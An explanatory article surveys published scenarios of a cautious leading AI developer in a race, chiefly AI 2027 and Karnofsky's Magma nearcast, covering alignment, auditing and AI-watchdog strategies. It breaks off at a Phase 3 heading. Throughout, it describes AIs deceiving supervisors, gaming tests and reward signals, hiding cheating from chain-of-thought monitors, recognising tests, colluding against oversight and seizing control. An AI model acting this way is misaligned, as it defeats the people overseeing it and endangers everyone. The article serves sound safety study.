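# Published scenarios of what a cautious leading AI company could do in a race

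## What these scenarios are and what choices a leader has

Since 2022 a handful of researchers and forecasters have published scenarios about an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that is ahead of everyone else and fears its own system may be dangerous. Each scenario is a detailed, step-by-step account of one possible future. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It starts in mid-2025, goes month by month from January 2027, and follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, past the point where its AI outperforms every human researcher. Other authors put a government project or an especially careful company in the same position. The leader is the company or state that has the most capable systems at a given moment.

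These scenarios involve transformative AI and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than a chatbot. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An example would be a system that could run most scientific research by itself and so fit decades of medical progress into a few years. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, so one system would beat the best mathematician at proofs and the best diplomat at negotiation. In its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

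### Why the leader has a choice to make

These scenarios require four conditions at once: the developer is ahead, its system may have the wrong goals, the evidence about those goals is unclear, and a pause may let a rival pass. The developer could wait if it had no rivals. Clear proof of danger would make it much easier to persuade its board and its government.

A lead is the number of calendar months the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. If the rival will have in March what the leader has in December, the lead is three months. But calendar months can be a misleading measure once AI starts to speed up AI research. Forecasters measure that speed-up with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company does in one week the research that would take humans alone a week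 and a half.

Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the multiplier only to algorithms, the methods that turn compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems) into performance. They attribute about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to more compute. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, because new chips still arrive at the usual rate. The multiplier also accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which is why 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder raise it only to 4 in the story.

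An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. One model finds a cheaper way to train models, and the next model, trained that way, finds the next improvement sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if progress were 100 times faster, the cost of training a model of a given quality might halve every 3.65 days instead of every year, but perhaps only five to ten times before further research stops producing gains.

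When AI speeds up research, a short lead can mean a wide gap in what the systems can do. By August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind and works at a multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25. At a multiplier of 10, two months of work equals about twenty months of algorithmic research at the old human pace. A leader that stops for eight weeks therefore gives up far more progress than it would have a few years earlier.

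The leader fears that its AI will be misaligned, meaning that it will have goals other than those the developer intended. Developers train goals into a model because they cannot write them in directly, and what the model learns depends on what the training process can check. For example, an AI research assistant rewarded for impressive results may learn to hide failed experiments, even though its developers wanted honesty. An adversarially misaligned system also works against the developer to pursue its goals. Such an assistant would secretly sabotage the safety tests that might expose it, which would undermine the developer's evidence about whether it is safe. In *AI 2027*, researchers see fewer dishonest acts from one model as training continues, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

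Under these conditions, the leader has a deployment problem, which is deciding when and how to use or release powerful AI while others are close to building their own. Suppose a company finishes a model in June that could do most of its research. One test result is worrying, and a rival will have a similar model in August. The company can put the model to work, lock it away, or publish the worrying result, and it can defend each choice as cautious.

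Real developers describe their position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, while not building it forgoes the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic then delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

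Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, does not accept that competition is what forces a leader to race. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI development is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all the players would prefer to hold back together but each feels forced to continue. If he is right, some developers would race even if every rival offered to stop, so a well-designed agreement among companies would not be enough. The AI Futures Project is pessimistic for a related reason. It expects the winner of the race to have little lead and does not expect it to slow down alone.

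### Forecasts, recommendations and thinking aids

Authors write these scenarios for three different purposes, and the same happy or terrible ending means something different in each.

*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the main players, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The story has two endings. The authors first wrote the one that seemed most plausible to them, in which the company races on. Then they went back to the same branching point and wrote what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control. The second ending therefore shows how things could go well from that point, and is not meant to be as likely as the first. It is not meant as advice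 either, since the authors reject many of the choices in both endings, though they do think slowing down is better than racing.

Plan A, the main scenario of *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence to 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post. *AI 2040* predicts what would happen if governments adopted the plan, but not that they will adopt it. The scenario's good ending is therefore some evidence that the plan would work, as strong as the reasoning behind each step, but no evidence that anyone will choose it.

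*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues for testing plans this way. The author of a plan keeps asking what happens next, and whether every player has already taken the steps that best serve its own interests. A plan is flawed if it works only because China or a rival company fails to pursue its interests. The AI Futures Project found a flaw in its own draft by doing this. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could replace its best programmers. It then noticed that much of the technology for verification did not exist. Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, for instance by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre. The group added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story.

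The third kind of scenario is a thinking aid. Karnofsky coined the word "nearcast" for answering strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world much like today's. He modeled the term on the election "nowcast", which estimates who would win if the vote were held today. A typical nearcast asks what a company should do this year if it expects to build transformative AI within twelve months. Karnofsky put an imagined careful company, Magma, in that position, though he expected the real transition to be less abrupt. A nearcast should be judged by whether its advice still holds under looser assumptions. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) also uses Magma, in an informal playbook for a version of the company that cares only about preventing an AI or human takeover.

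All three kinds share some weaknesses. A story follows one path and does not mark which steps its authors are sure of. People also tend to judge an event likelier once they can picture it, and the AI Futures Project names fixation on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Scenario planning, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes it, is meant to avoid this by testing a strategy against several plausible futures. That is hard to do here because, as Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth as Plan A. A competing plan may look cleaner than Plan A only because nobody has written out how it could go wrong.

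### The options open to a leader

The simplest option is to continue, and a careful developer can have reasons to do so. Clymer argues that until AI speeds up AI software research about threefold, systems are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, while moving fast brings investment, influence and more convincing demonstrations of risk. After that point, the drawbacks of moving fast grow and the benefits mostly shrink.

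A leader can also continue at almost full speed with added safeguards, such as extra safety training and closer monitoring. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes this compromise in *AI 2027*. It is attractive because the company loses little time, but it may not do much against an adversarially misaligned system, since more training can teach such a system to hide its misalignment better.

Slowing down alone means "burning the lead", or using some or all of it for safety work instead of greater capability. A company three months ahead might stop capability research for two months and move its staff and chips to safety testing. At the extreme, a developer lets a rival overtake it for good. Clymer calls this "self-destruction" and still lists it as a serious option. It frees resources for safety, eases the pressure on the frontrunners, and makes the company's warnings more credible because it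 has given something up.

The leader can merge with a rival or buy it out, which turns two racing teams into one with more compute. Governments can force the same result. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against 10% for China's DeepCent. Such mergers leave the foreign rival in the race and concentrate power in fewer hands.

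A leader can also influence rivals by sharing safety methods, which makes caution easier for them. For example, it might publish a test that detects when a model is lying about its results. This helps if rivals want to be careful but don't know how, and much less if they don't care. Some safety research also helps people build stronger systems.

Calling in the government means showing officials the evidence and asking for oversight, regulation or help with security. A government can order every company in its country to slow down, which no company can do. But the company gives up control, and officials may decide that the country must win the race.

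Governments can also seek a treaty, whose strength depends on verification. People disagree about how early to try. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard. Lifland would resume research only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

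Last, the leader's government can hinder rivals through chip export controls, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. This could lengthen a lead without slowing the leader, but it risks war and makes a treaty harder to reach. It may also fail. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks.

### Six questions to put to every scenario

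The same option can end well in one scenario and badly in another, usually because the authors assumed different facts. Six questions make those assumptions explicit.

1. How long is the lead? Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months, while OpenBrain has two. Real leads look closer to OpenBrain's. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes, Anthropic's chief executive estimates that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that their advantage over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Theft can also erase a lead overnight.

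2. Can misalignment be detected? Much depends on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which people can read if it stays in ordinary language. OpenAI caught a model cheating on its tests partly because it had written "let's hack" there. In *AI 2027* the models come to reason in long strings of numbers that humans cannot read. The authors say that with readable English the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

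3. Can it be fixed in the time bought? A leader with a two-month lead needs a two-month repair. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view no leader can do it alone, however willing it is to burn its lead.

4. Are rivals' systems safe? If the rival's AI is just as misaligned, being overtaken moves the disaster to another building, and the leader's restraint has bought only a delay. If the rival's AI does what its makers want, the leader has lost a contest for power, which may be very bad but is a different kind of loss.

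5. What does the government do? It may stay out, take over, order a slowdown or push the leader to go faster. Authors have a lot of freedom here, and a scenario can turn on one president's decision.

6. Who controls the result? Solving alignment does not settle this. The AI Futures Project warns that if a company does align its AI, a tiny group, or possibly one person, could control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and that some of the choices open to them would amount to taking over the world.

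## Karnofsky's imagined careful company: making its own system safe

Magma, the careful company in Holden Karnofsky's nearcast, is better placed than almost any other leader in these scenarios because it has months to spare and wants to use them for safety work. The open question is whether that work would succeed. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) goes through the measures such a company could take and explains how they might fail. It draws heavily on Karnofsky's conversations with the researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman.

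### The premises

Magma's leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within a year, and they have not unknowingly built it already. They train their AI using "human feedback on diverse tasks". People give it many kinds of work and rate the results, which Karnofsky compares to giving a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training repeatedly adjusts the AI to earn better ratings, until it is very good at getting them.

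Karnofsky offers two possible reasons why Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying a similar but less safe system first. Magma may have more money, better algorithms or better staff than its competitors, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is. The scenario therefore doesn't require a long lead. A company two months ahead of a rival that would also wait a year can delay roughly as long as a company a year ahead of a reckless rival.

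In other respects the world is like that of 2022. Nobody can say much about what happens inside a model. AI has many commercial uses, but it cannot run scientific research by itself. Annual economic growth has not reached 30%, which is about ten times the usual rate.

Karnofsky asks what the leaders of such a company should do if their main aim were to prevent a catastrophe, whether from their own AI or from a less cautious company's. He does not predict that they would be careful, and he thinks the outcome depends partly on how cautious they turn out to be.

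He takes the danger from an analysis Cotra published earlier in 2022, which argued that the simplest route to transformative AI through human feedback would produce systems that try to overpower humanity by force. Cotra reasoned that whenever a human judge mistakenly approves something that only looks good, the AI learns that fooling the judge is rewarded. If Magma punishes every bad act it sees, the AI may only learn to behave until it has a real chance to take over. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Karnofsky adopts the argument as a premise but warns that he is less sure of it than his wording suggests.

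A sufficiently capable system might need only unrestricted access to the internet to take over. It could break into other computers, copy itself until its copies rivaled the human population, and manipulate people into acting for it. Karnofsky discusses Magma's dealings with less careful rivals separately.

Karnofsky wants Magma's AI to help make the company's systems safe, for example by doing safety research and patching security holes. Before Magma can trust an AI with such work, it needs evidence of a few basic properties. These include honesty (giving non-deceptive answers to fairly simple questions), corrigibility (letting people change it or shut it down) and legibility (helping people understand its reasoning). If someone asks a legible AI for a better solar panel, it explains the engineering well enough for a human team to build one, rather than giving instructions that work for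 reasons no one understands. Karnofsky also lists value alignment, which means pursuing what humans would want if they fully understood what the AI was doing. He thinks the other properties may be easier to train, though an AI could convincingly appear to have any of them without actually having it.

### Training the system

Magma needs accurate feedback so that it does not reward the AI for tricks. Suppose the AI writes a program and also tampers with the testing environment so that the program seems to work better than it does. If the supervisor (the people and automated checks that hand out ratings) misses the tampering, training makes the AI more likely to look for such tricks. Magma can split the code into small pieces and check each one, have two AIs argue for and against approving it, or spend far more time on every rating. It can also penalize hard-to-spot misbehavior extra severely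 to make up for the cases it misses.

In their response to the nearcast, Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland say they think severe punishment would work less well than Karnofsky hopes. He suggested that even a small rise in the odds of catching deception could make deception much less attractive. They reply that the supervisor must also know how often it misses each kind of offence, and must almost never punish honest work by mistake.

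To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose honest work earns 1 point and undetected cheating earns 2. The supervisor believes it catches half of all cheating and sets the penalty at 2 points, so it expects cheating to earn nothing on average (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0). If it really catches only 5%, cheating earns 1.8 points on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2), which is still more than honest work earns. A penalty of 20 points reduces that average to 0.9. But every honest answer the supervisor wrongly flags then scores −20 instead of 1, and if this happens more than about once in 210 honest answers, cheating again earns more on average.

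Even with perfect feedback, the AI will meet situations in the world that it never met in training. The most important is a real opportunity to take control. An AI with hidden aims could pass every test and act only when it had such an opportunity, and Magma cannot safely create one as a test. The nearest substitute is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that tempt the AI to deceive them, resist shutdown or grab resources, and penalise it whenever it does any of these. They hope the AI will learn a reliable aversion to such acts, or at least come to suspect that every apparent opportunity is another test.

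In Karnofsky's example of how far this could go, Magma trains out bad behaviour in the worst 1% of cases, then in the worst 1% of those it can still find, and so on for five rounds. The fifth round covers cases so rare that they would make up only one in ten billion (0.01⁵) in ordinary training. Karnofsky does not conclude that the risk of disaster would be this low, because the world contains opportunities that no round of training included. A capable AI might also work out that the punished cases were all tests and recognise when an opportunity is real. He would worry much less if researchers could simulate a chance to take over the world so convincingly that the AI acted as if it were real.

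Evidence from 2025 supports both the hope and the worry. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert acts in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also produced more remarks that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself improved its behaviour. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain would persist outside a test.

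Magma also prepares in case training fails. It can keep the AI off the internet, use other AIs to find security holes, and look for employees whom an AI could blackmail or persuade to help it. It can ask for a readable guide to building a new technology instead of letting the AI build it. These steps limit the damage a misaligned AI can do, and the AI may never try to cause harm if it sees no chance of success. Some of the steps are slow, which is one of the clearest reasons why Magma's extra months matter. Patching one security hole may take days, but writing a secure operating system takes far longer, even if a very clever AI proposes it.

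### Testing it and looking inside

Because the AI may be pretending to behave well, Magma needs ways to find out whether training has worked. One is a surprise audit, in which the company takes a piece of AI-written code that its normal process has passed as safe and examines it with 100 times the usual effort. If the audit uncovers deception, Karnofsky wants Magma to conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than penalise the AI and carry on.

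Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, its researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The result supports Karnofsky's hope for audits, but it is weaker evidence that audits would work on a model that acquires an aim by accident and has learned to protect it.

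Magma can also give an AI a reason to reveal that it wants power. In Karnofsky's example, the company puts the AI in a virtual world where its job is to assist weaker AIs, but where it could also seize control of everything. The company promises that, whatever the AI does, it will spend $10 million running that world and then shut it down without punishing the AI. An AI that wants power could gain $10 million of computing by seizing control, and doing so would warn Magma.

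The test fails if the AI behaves well so that Magma will trust later systems with similar aims. Karnofsky hopes that few AIs would be motivated by such a distant and uncertain reward. Lifland is not persuaded that this is true of very advanced AIs. If an AI valued a takeover of the real world at $10 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of helping to bring it about would be worth $10 million, as much as the offer.

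Experiments on weaker models could show how often bad behaviour appears as feedback gets less accurate or models get larger. Karnofsky hopes for something like "scaling laws for alignment", regular patterns that would help Magma identify the most dangerous kinds of system. The most informative case would be an AI that understands its situation and could overpower its supervisors, but nobody should experiment on such a system.

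Direct inspection would avoid much of this guesswork. If researchers could read an AI's internal calculations, they could check whether it believed its own answers. Karnofsky's main advice is to save such a tool for testing, so that the AI gets no training in how to fool it. If Magma instead rewarded the AI whenever its internals looked honest, it might train the AI to make them look honest. As a compromise, Siegmann and Lifland suggest training with one tool and holding back another that works very differently.

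OpenAI has since seen the same thing happen with written reasoning. Its researchers reported in March 2025 that when they heavily penalised a model in training for thoughts like "let's hack", it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This supports Karnofsky's advice, and it matters for the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, which relies on readable reasoning. Karnofsky expected methods for inspecting a model's internals to end up somewhere between useless and decisive. He thought almost every other measure would be weaker if these methods made no progress at all.

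### Weaker systems and AI watchdogs

Some of the work may not need Magma's most capable AI. A limited system might have no information about its own situation and work on one narrow problem, such as analysing another model's internals. It might be myopic, optimising only for the immediate result, so that long-term deception would gain it nothing. Or Magma might reward it for producing a plan that a human finds sensible, whether or not the plan later works. It could still try to fool the reader, but it couldn't earn rewards by secretly tampering with the world to get results.

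Karnofsky doubts that limited systems would be enough for everything Magma needs. Lifland doubts that fooling the reader is much harder than tampering with the world, especially once the plans are beyond the reader's ability. Lifland also expects AIs to fall behind if they must work in steps humans can approve, just as a million chess players rated 1500 could not combine to beat one rated 2800. Experience since then favours Lifland on this point. In its January 2025 report on its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding correct final answers. It had also tried scoring individual steps, but found the steps hard to define and the scores easy to game.

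Karnofsky's strategy centres on AIs that check one another. Some look for deception in other AIs' work, some invent temptations for adversarial training, and some search for security holes. He argues that the AI doing the checking does not have to be smarter than the one it checks, because a similar AI will notice the same openings for deception, including those that no human would think of. The supervision also improves as AIs become more capable.

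But when one AI accuses another of lying, a human has to decide which to believe. The dispute may be too technical to follow, or the AIs may have learned which arguments persuade people regardless of the truth. Siegmann and Lifland are more pessimistic about this than Karnofsky. They point out that human debates do not reliably favour the truth, and that in earlier experiments on AI debate, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

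The watchdogs might also collude. If an AI proposes a plan that would eventually put AIs in charge, a watchdog that notices may keep quiet because it expects the new rulers to reward it. The risk depends largely on what kind of goals the AIs acquire. An AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips may accept its own shutdown to help a successor, whereas one that wants to own the paperclips itself gains little from a takeover that happens after Magma has replaced it.

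In Siegmann and Lifland's worst case, AIs have goals of that impersonal kind and treat their own choices as evidence of what other AIs will choose. Such AIs could cooperate without exchanging a message, and Siegmann and Lifland found no promising remedy except making the AIs less capable. Karnofsky's remedy is to vary the watchdogs. Magma can give them different training, sizes and information, and can penalise some for false alarms and others for missed problems, which makes it harder for the AIs to coordinate a deception.

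Even a good system of checks may stop working as AIs become more capable. Magma would use AIs it trusts to supervise slightly more capable ones, then repeat the process, and the checks could fail in any round. If each of ten rounds had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%. Karnofsky therefore hopes that AIs will at some point design successors that are safe without supervision. If only extraordinarily capable AIs can do this, Magma would have to go through many risky rounds first.

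### How likely Magma is to succeed

Karnofsky gives no single probability of an AI takeover in this nearcast, but he has little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 90%. He would worry most about a sudden jump in capability. An AI far ahead of its supervisors could fool the people rating it, recognise tests, disguise its internal workings and overwhelm the humans with false accusations against other AIs. One large jump could defeat all of Magma's measures, so they are less independent than they look. Karnofsky takes seriously the reply that a company can always run a powerful new method on less compute, and so get a system only slightly better than the ones it already trusts.

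Assuming everything in the nearcast, Siegmann put the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 56%, and Lifland put it at 25%. Each was 90% confident that, after a few months of full-time thought, their own estimate would fall within a given range, which was 42% to 78% for Siegmann and 10% to 50% for Lifland.

Much of the gap comes from different ideas of what Magma has to achieve. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that an AI which does what its users intend is good enough. Lifland was more than 95% sure that Magma would eventually need an AI with such good values that humanity could safely hand it full control of the future. Lifland's 25% is the sum of four ways of getting there:

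| Route to a fully value-aligned AI | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| Theoretical insights nobody has foreseen | 10% |
| A mathematical theory of how agents reason | 5% |
| An inelegant method, such as AI debate, that simply works | 5% |
| AI-assisted inspection of internals, followed by redirecting the AI's goals | 5% |

Siegmann's calculation begins with a 10% to 60% chance that AI turns out to follow its users' intentions without months of special work, a possibility Lifland's list does not include. If that work is needed, Siegmann gives Magma an even chance of having useful AI assistants. Magma succeeds 50% to 90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them. The midpoints of these ranges give an overall chance of success of about 61%, close to the 56% from Siegmann's full model. For someone who rules out the first possibility, the same midpoints give only 40%.

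Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much difference more effort would make. They found it easier to imagine losing people than gaining them, so they estimated the effect of losing half of those working on AI risk, weighted by talent, and used it as a guide to the effect of doubling the work. They measured the loss as a share of the remaining chance of success. If risk rose from 20% to 25%, for example, the chance of success would fall from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%. Lifland estimated a loss of 3% (0.5% to 10%) and Siegmann 0.4% (0.1% to 2%). These losses would lower Lifland's forecast chance of success from 25% to about 24.3% and Siegmann's from 56% to about 55.8%.

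These effects are small, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce it. Lifland thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which effort can't change. Siegmann thinks the number of people working on it is either so low or so high that doubling it wouldn't matter. But neither figure measures the value of Magma's delay. Lifland assumed a delay of six months or more and cautious leadership, and might have been significantly more pessimistic without them.

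### Success through modest measures and luck

In his 2023 essay "Success without dignity", Karnofsky considered a world in which people take much less care. He chose the title in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing AI safety researcher who regards disaster as close to certain. In this world, the groups that work on misaligned AI gain almost no people or influence after 2023 and make no surprising discoveries. Karnofsky still puts the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover at more than 10%.

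Karnofsky's argument begins with AI of roughly human ability, which he thinks may be easy to align. A model that has read an enormous amount of human writing already has the concept of doing what someone hopes it will do, and a little training with feedback might be enough to get it to act on that concept. It also has the concept of fooling its supervisor, but a human-level AI may find this hard to do reliably when there are even basic audits. Karnofsky noted that the best models of the time had been trained on a great deal of text and very little on the outcomes of long tasks, and he guessed that this balance would become less favorable. It has, as DeepSeek's method for R1 shows, so this part of the argument is now weaker.

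He then adds some precautions that take little extra effort: using AIs to monitor other AIs, testing heavily with hostile inputs and perhaps training on internal states. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to invest in these, such as avoiding lawsuits. If alignment takes little extra effort, aligned human-level AIs will greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

A large population of aligned AIs could do a great deal of safety research. One decisive success might be enough, so this research would not have to keep pace with capability research indefinitely. The AIs might find a method of alignment that needs few resources and also works for more capable systems. They might produce such clear evidence of danger that governments impose strict monitoring. Or they might become so good at closing security holes that people can contain even very capable AIs. After any of these successes, misaligned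 AIs would be rare, and the aligned majority could help keep them rare.

One objection is that AI might pass through the human level too quickly for any of this to happen. Karnofsky accepts that there may be only months between human-level AI and something far more capable, but thinks large numbers of AIs could do a lot in that time. He is more worried that the AIs' research will mainly lead to smarter AI, which he thinks is more likely than it mainly leading to more copies of human-level AI. More copies would keep the problem manageable for longer.

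Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes the starting point. According to Karnofsky's summary of their exchange, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares sees deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous by default. If he is right, the company may have no safe human-level AI researchers to build on. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident of this view after much more thought, but not certain of it.

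A researcher who had published on the subject in *AI Magazine* replied to the essay with a more specific reason for doubt. A capable AI would form several theories about where its rewards come from. One is that they come from doing what the supervisor hopes for, and another is that they come from a physical signal in a computer. Even if the AI thinks the first theory is much more plausible, it can easily test the second by tampering with the signal. An AI that plans far ahead has a lot to gain if the test succeeds, so it may try it. The objection applies only to AIs that plan far ahead for reward, and Karnofsky leaves open whether training produces such AIs.

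Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, challenges the last step, where aligned AIs protect the world by outnumbering the rest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust good AIs enough to let them do what defence requires. Karnofsky answers that history contains few signs that attack has such an advantage, since capable people have wanted to cause mass destruction and have not managed it alone. That record is only moderately reassuring, because none of those people could copy themselves as an AI could.

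Karnofsky thinks the three main objections, about speed, dangerous aims and weak defence, are each less than 50% likely to be right. But any one of them might be enough to make the story fail. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be about a 22% chance that all three were wrong. That is still more than the 10% he set out to defend, but in most cases a world without a Magma would depend on luck.

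## The same imagined company facing its rivals

Even if Magma's safety work succeeds and gives it a powerful AI it can trust, other developers may be only months away from building one that nobody should trust. Later in 2022, Karnofsky took up this half of the problem in *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022), which compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine is big enough to endanger everyone. A developer that rushes may set off a mine, but if it moves slowly, someone less careful may get ahead and set one off.

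Karnofsky calls these two dangers action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the chance that Magma's own AI turns out to be misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the chance that another developer's AI does so while Magma holds back. Many of Magma's options lower one risk and raise the other. For example, an extra month of testing makes Magma's system safer but also gives every rival a month to catch up.

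### An agency to watch the race

Karnofsky adds a second imagined actor, the International AI Agency (IAIA), which he named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks every project that might produce transformative AI, presses careless developers to improve, and tries to censure or shut down dangerous projects. It also does jobs that suit a neutral body better than a company, such as passing safety methods from one developer to another or helping two rivals reach a deal.

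Karnofsky leaves IAIA's legal form open. It could be a private nonprofit that inspects only the companies that agree to it, or an agency backed by a treaty. He mostly imagines a body whose strength is its reputation, with leading experts on staff and governments that follow its recommendations by default. Even a private IAIA would have some leverage, because its endorsement could help careful companies recruit, and cloud providers might give those companies priority access to chips.

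Karnofsky also assumes Magma and IAIA are both competent and well-meaning, and that each sees the other that way. He admits this is rosy, but makes the assumption to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. If the two distrust each other, Magma has to rely on steps that don't need IAIA's help, and IAIA may even work against it.

### Phase 1: nobody has a powerful AI they can trust

Karnofsky divides the story into three phases. Phase 1 lasts until Magma can be confident that one of its systems is both powerful enough to be transformative and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Magma may build a transformative system during Phase 1 and keep it locked away because it cannot tell whether the system is safe. Karnofsky avoids saying that the phase ends when someone "solves" alignment, because he expects each new level of capability to bring its own alignment problem, and a method that works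 on one system may fail on a more capable one.

Magma's main job in Phase 1 is to make its own AI safe. It also needs very strong security, because hackers might steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. A careless thief could then run the same AI without Magma's precautions. Good security also helps contain an AI that Magma does not yet trust. Ordinary commercial security would not be enough, because few companies try to withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

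Magma should also look for deals with rivals, from sharing safety information to a full merger. Karnofsky has in mind two companies that would both like to go slowly but hurry only because each fears that the other will get there first and be less careful. If they merge, or if each owns shares in the other, neither loses as much by coming second. Such deals should get easier once Magma is clearly ahead. In 2022 companies disagreed widely about which of them would matter in the end, and a company that expects to win has little reason to sell. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

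These deals look less promising if Karnofsky was right when he told Wiblin in 2025 that companies do not all wish they could slow down. Merging with a company that wants to race would still give Magma more compute and one fewer rival, but it would also bring in people who argue for speed.

Siegmann and Lifland suggest a more ambitious deal, in which the leading developers would agree to deploy whichever system proves best aligned, no matter who built it. Alignment depends partly on luck, so the company that spends most on safety may not end up with the safest AI. In their example, one company has a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI and another has a 4% chance. When the first company tests its system, more than half the time the results will lower its estimate of its own chance to below 4%.

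As an invented example, suppose the test catches 80% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. The first company would then get a bad result 73% of the time, and after a bad result the chance that its system was aligned would be only about 1.4%. The company would do better to stand aside for its rival and, at these odds, better still to persuade the rival to wait.

Magma must also decide what to tell other developers. Karnofsky would share safety methods and warnings widely, since even a careless developer may fix a problem it has heard about, but he would not share model weights with anyone. Deciding who should see demonstrations of what a new system can do is harder. A recording of an AI breaking into a bank's network would be good evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also make other developers want a system that can do the same. Magma could show the recording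 privately to officials and cautious developers, but it would need a way to decide which developers are cautious, and Karnofsky does not offer one. He wants companies to start practising these judgements early, and expects their first attempts to be clumsy.

IAIA spends Phase 1 trying to get other developers to behave like Magma. It finds out how close each project is to transformative AI and what safety tests the project runs, and it can recommend penalties for those that do too little.

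### Phase 2: Magma has a safe system and careless rivals are still coming

Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful AI it has good reason to trust, while less careful developers could still deploy a dangerous one. Magma continues the work of Phase 1 with much better tools.

Magma can use its AI to find and repair security holes throughout the economy before a misaligned AI exploits them. It can also sell AI products widely, so that a misaligned AI seeking money or allies has to compete with safe ones of similar ability, and careless developers earn less from their own systems. Other copies of the AI can search for signs of rogue AI, or develop alignment methods that need few enough resources for rivals to adopt.

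IAIA could then turn those methods into a standard. Any system above a certain capability would have to do as well on safety tests as if its developer had used the best available methods. States that refused inspections might lose access to Magma's products.

Magma has to keep improving its systems to maintain this protection, which weakens once a careless developer has a stronger AI than Magma's. To do so, Magma uses each trusted AI to help align the next.

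The strategy fails if alignment methods stop working on stronger systems, or if careless developers outspend Magma and pull ahead. It also fails if attack is so much easier than defence that dangerous AIs could cause a catastrophe even if safe AIs had several times their resources. In that case a lead no longer protects anyone, and somebody has to stop the dangerous projects directly.

Karnofsky accepts that, if nothing milder works, IAIA might recommend that governments use cyberattacks or the threat of military action to suppress AI development. Even asking governments to act is risky, because an official who hears that AI could soon decide the balance of power may conclude that their own country should build it first. For this reason, Karnofsky wants companies to form relationships with officials long before they need them.

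He can also imagine Magma deploying an AI that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because others are about to deploy something worse. He would allow this only as a last resort, since any company in Magma's position will tend to believe that the world is safer if it goes first.

### Phase 3: the remaining danger comes from people

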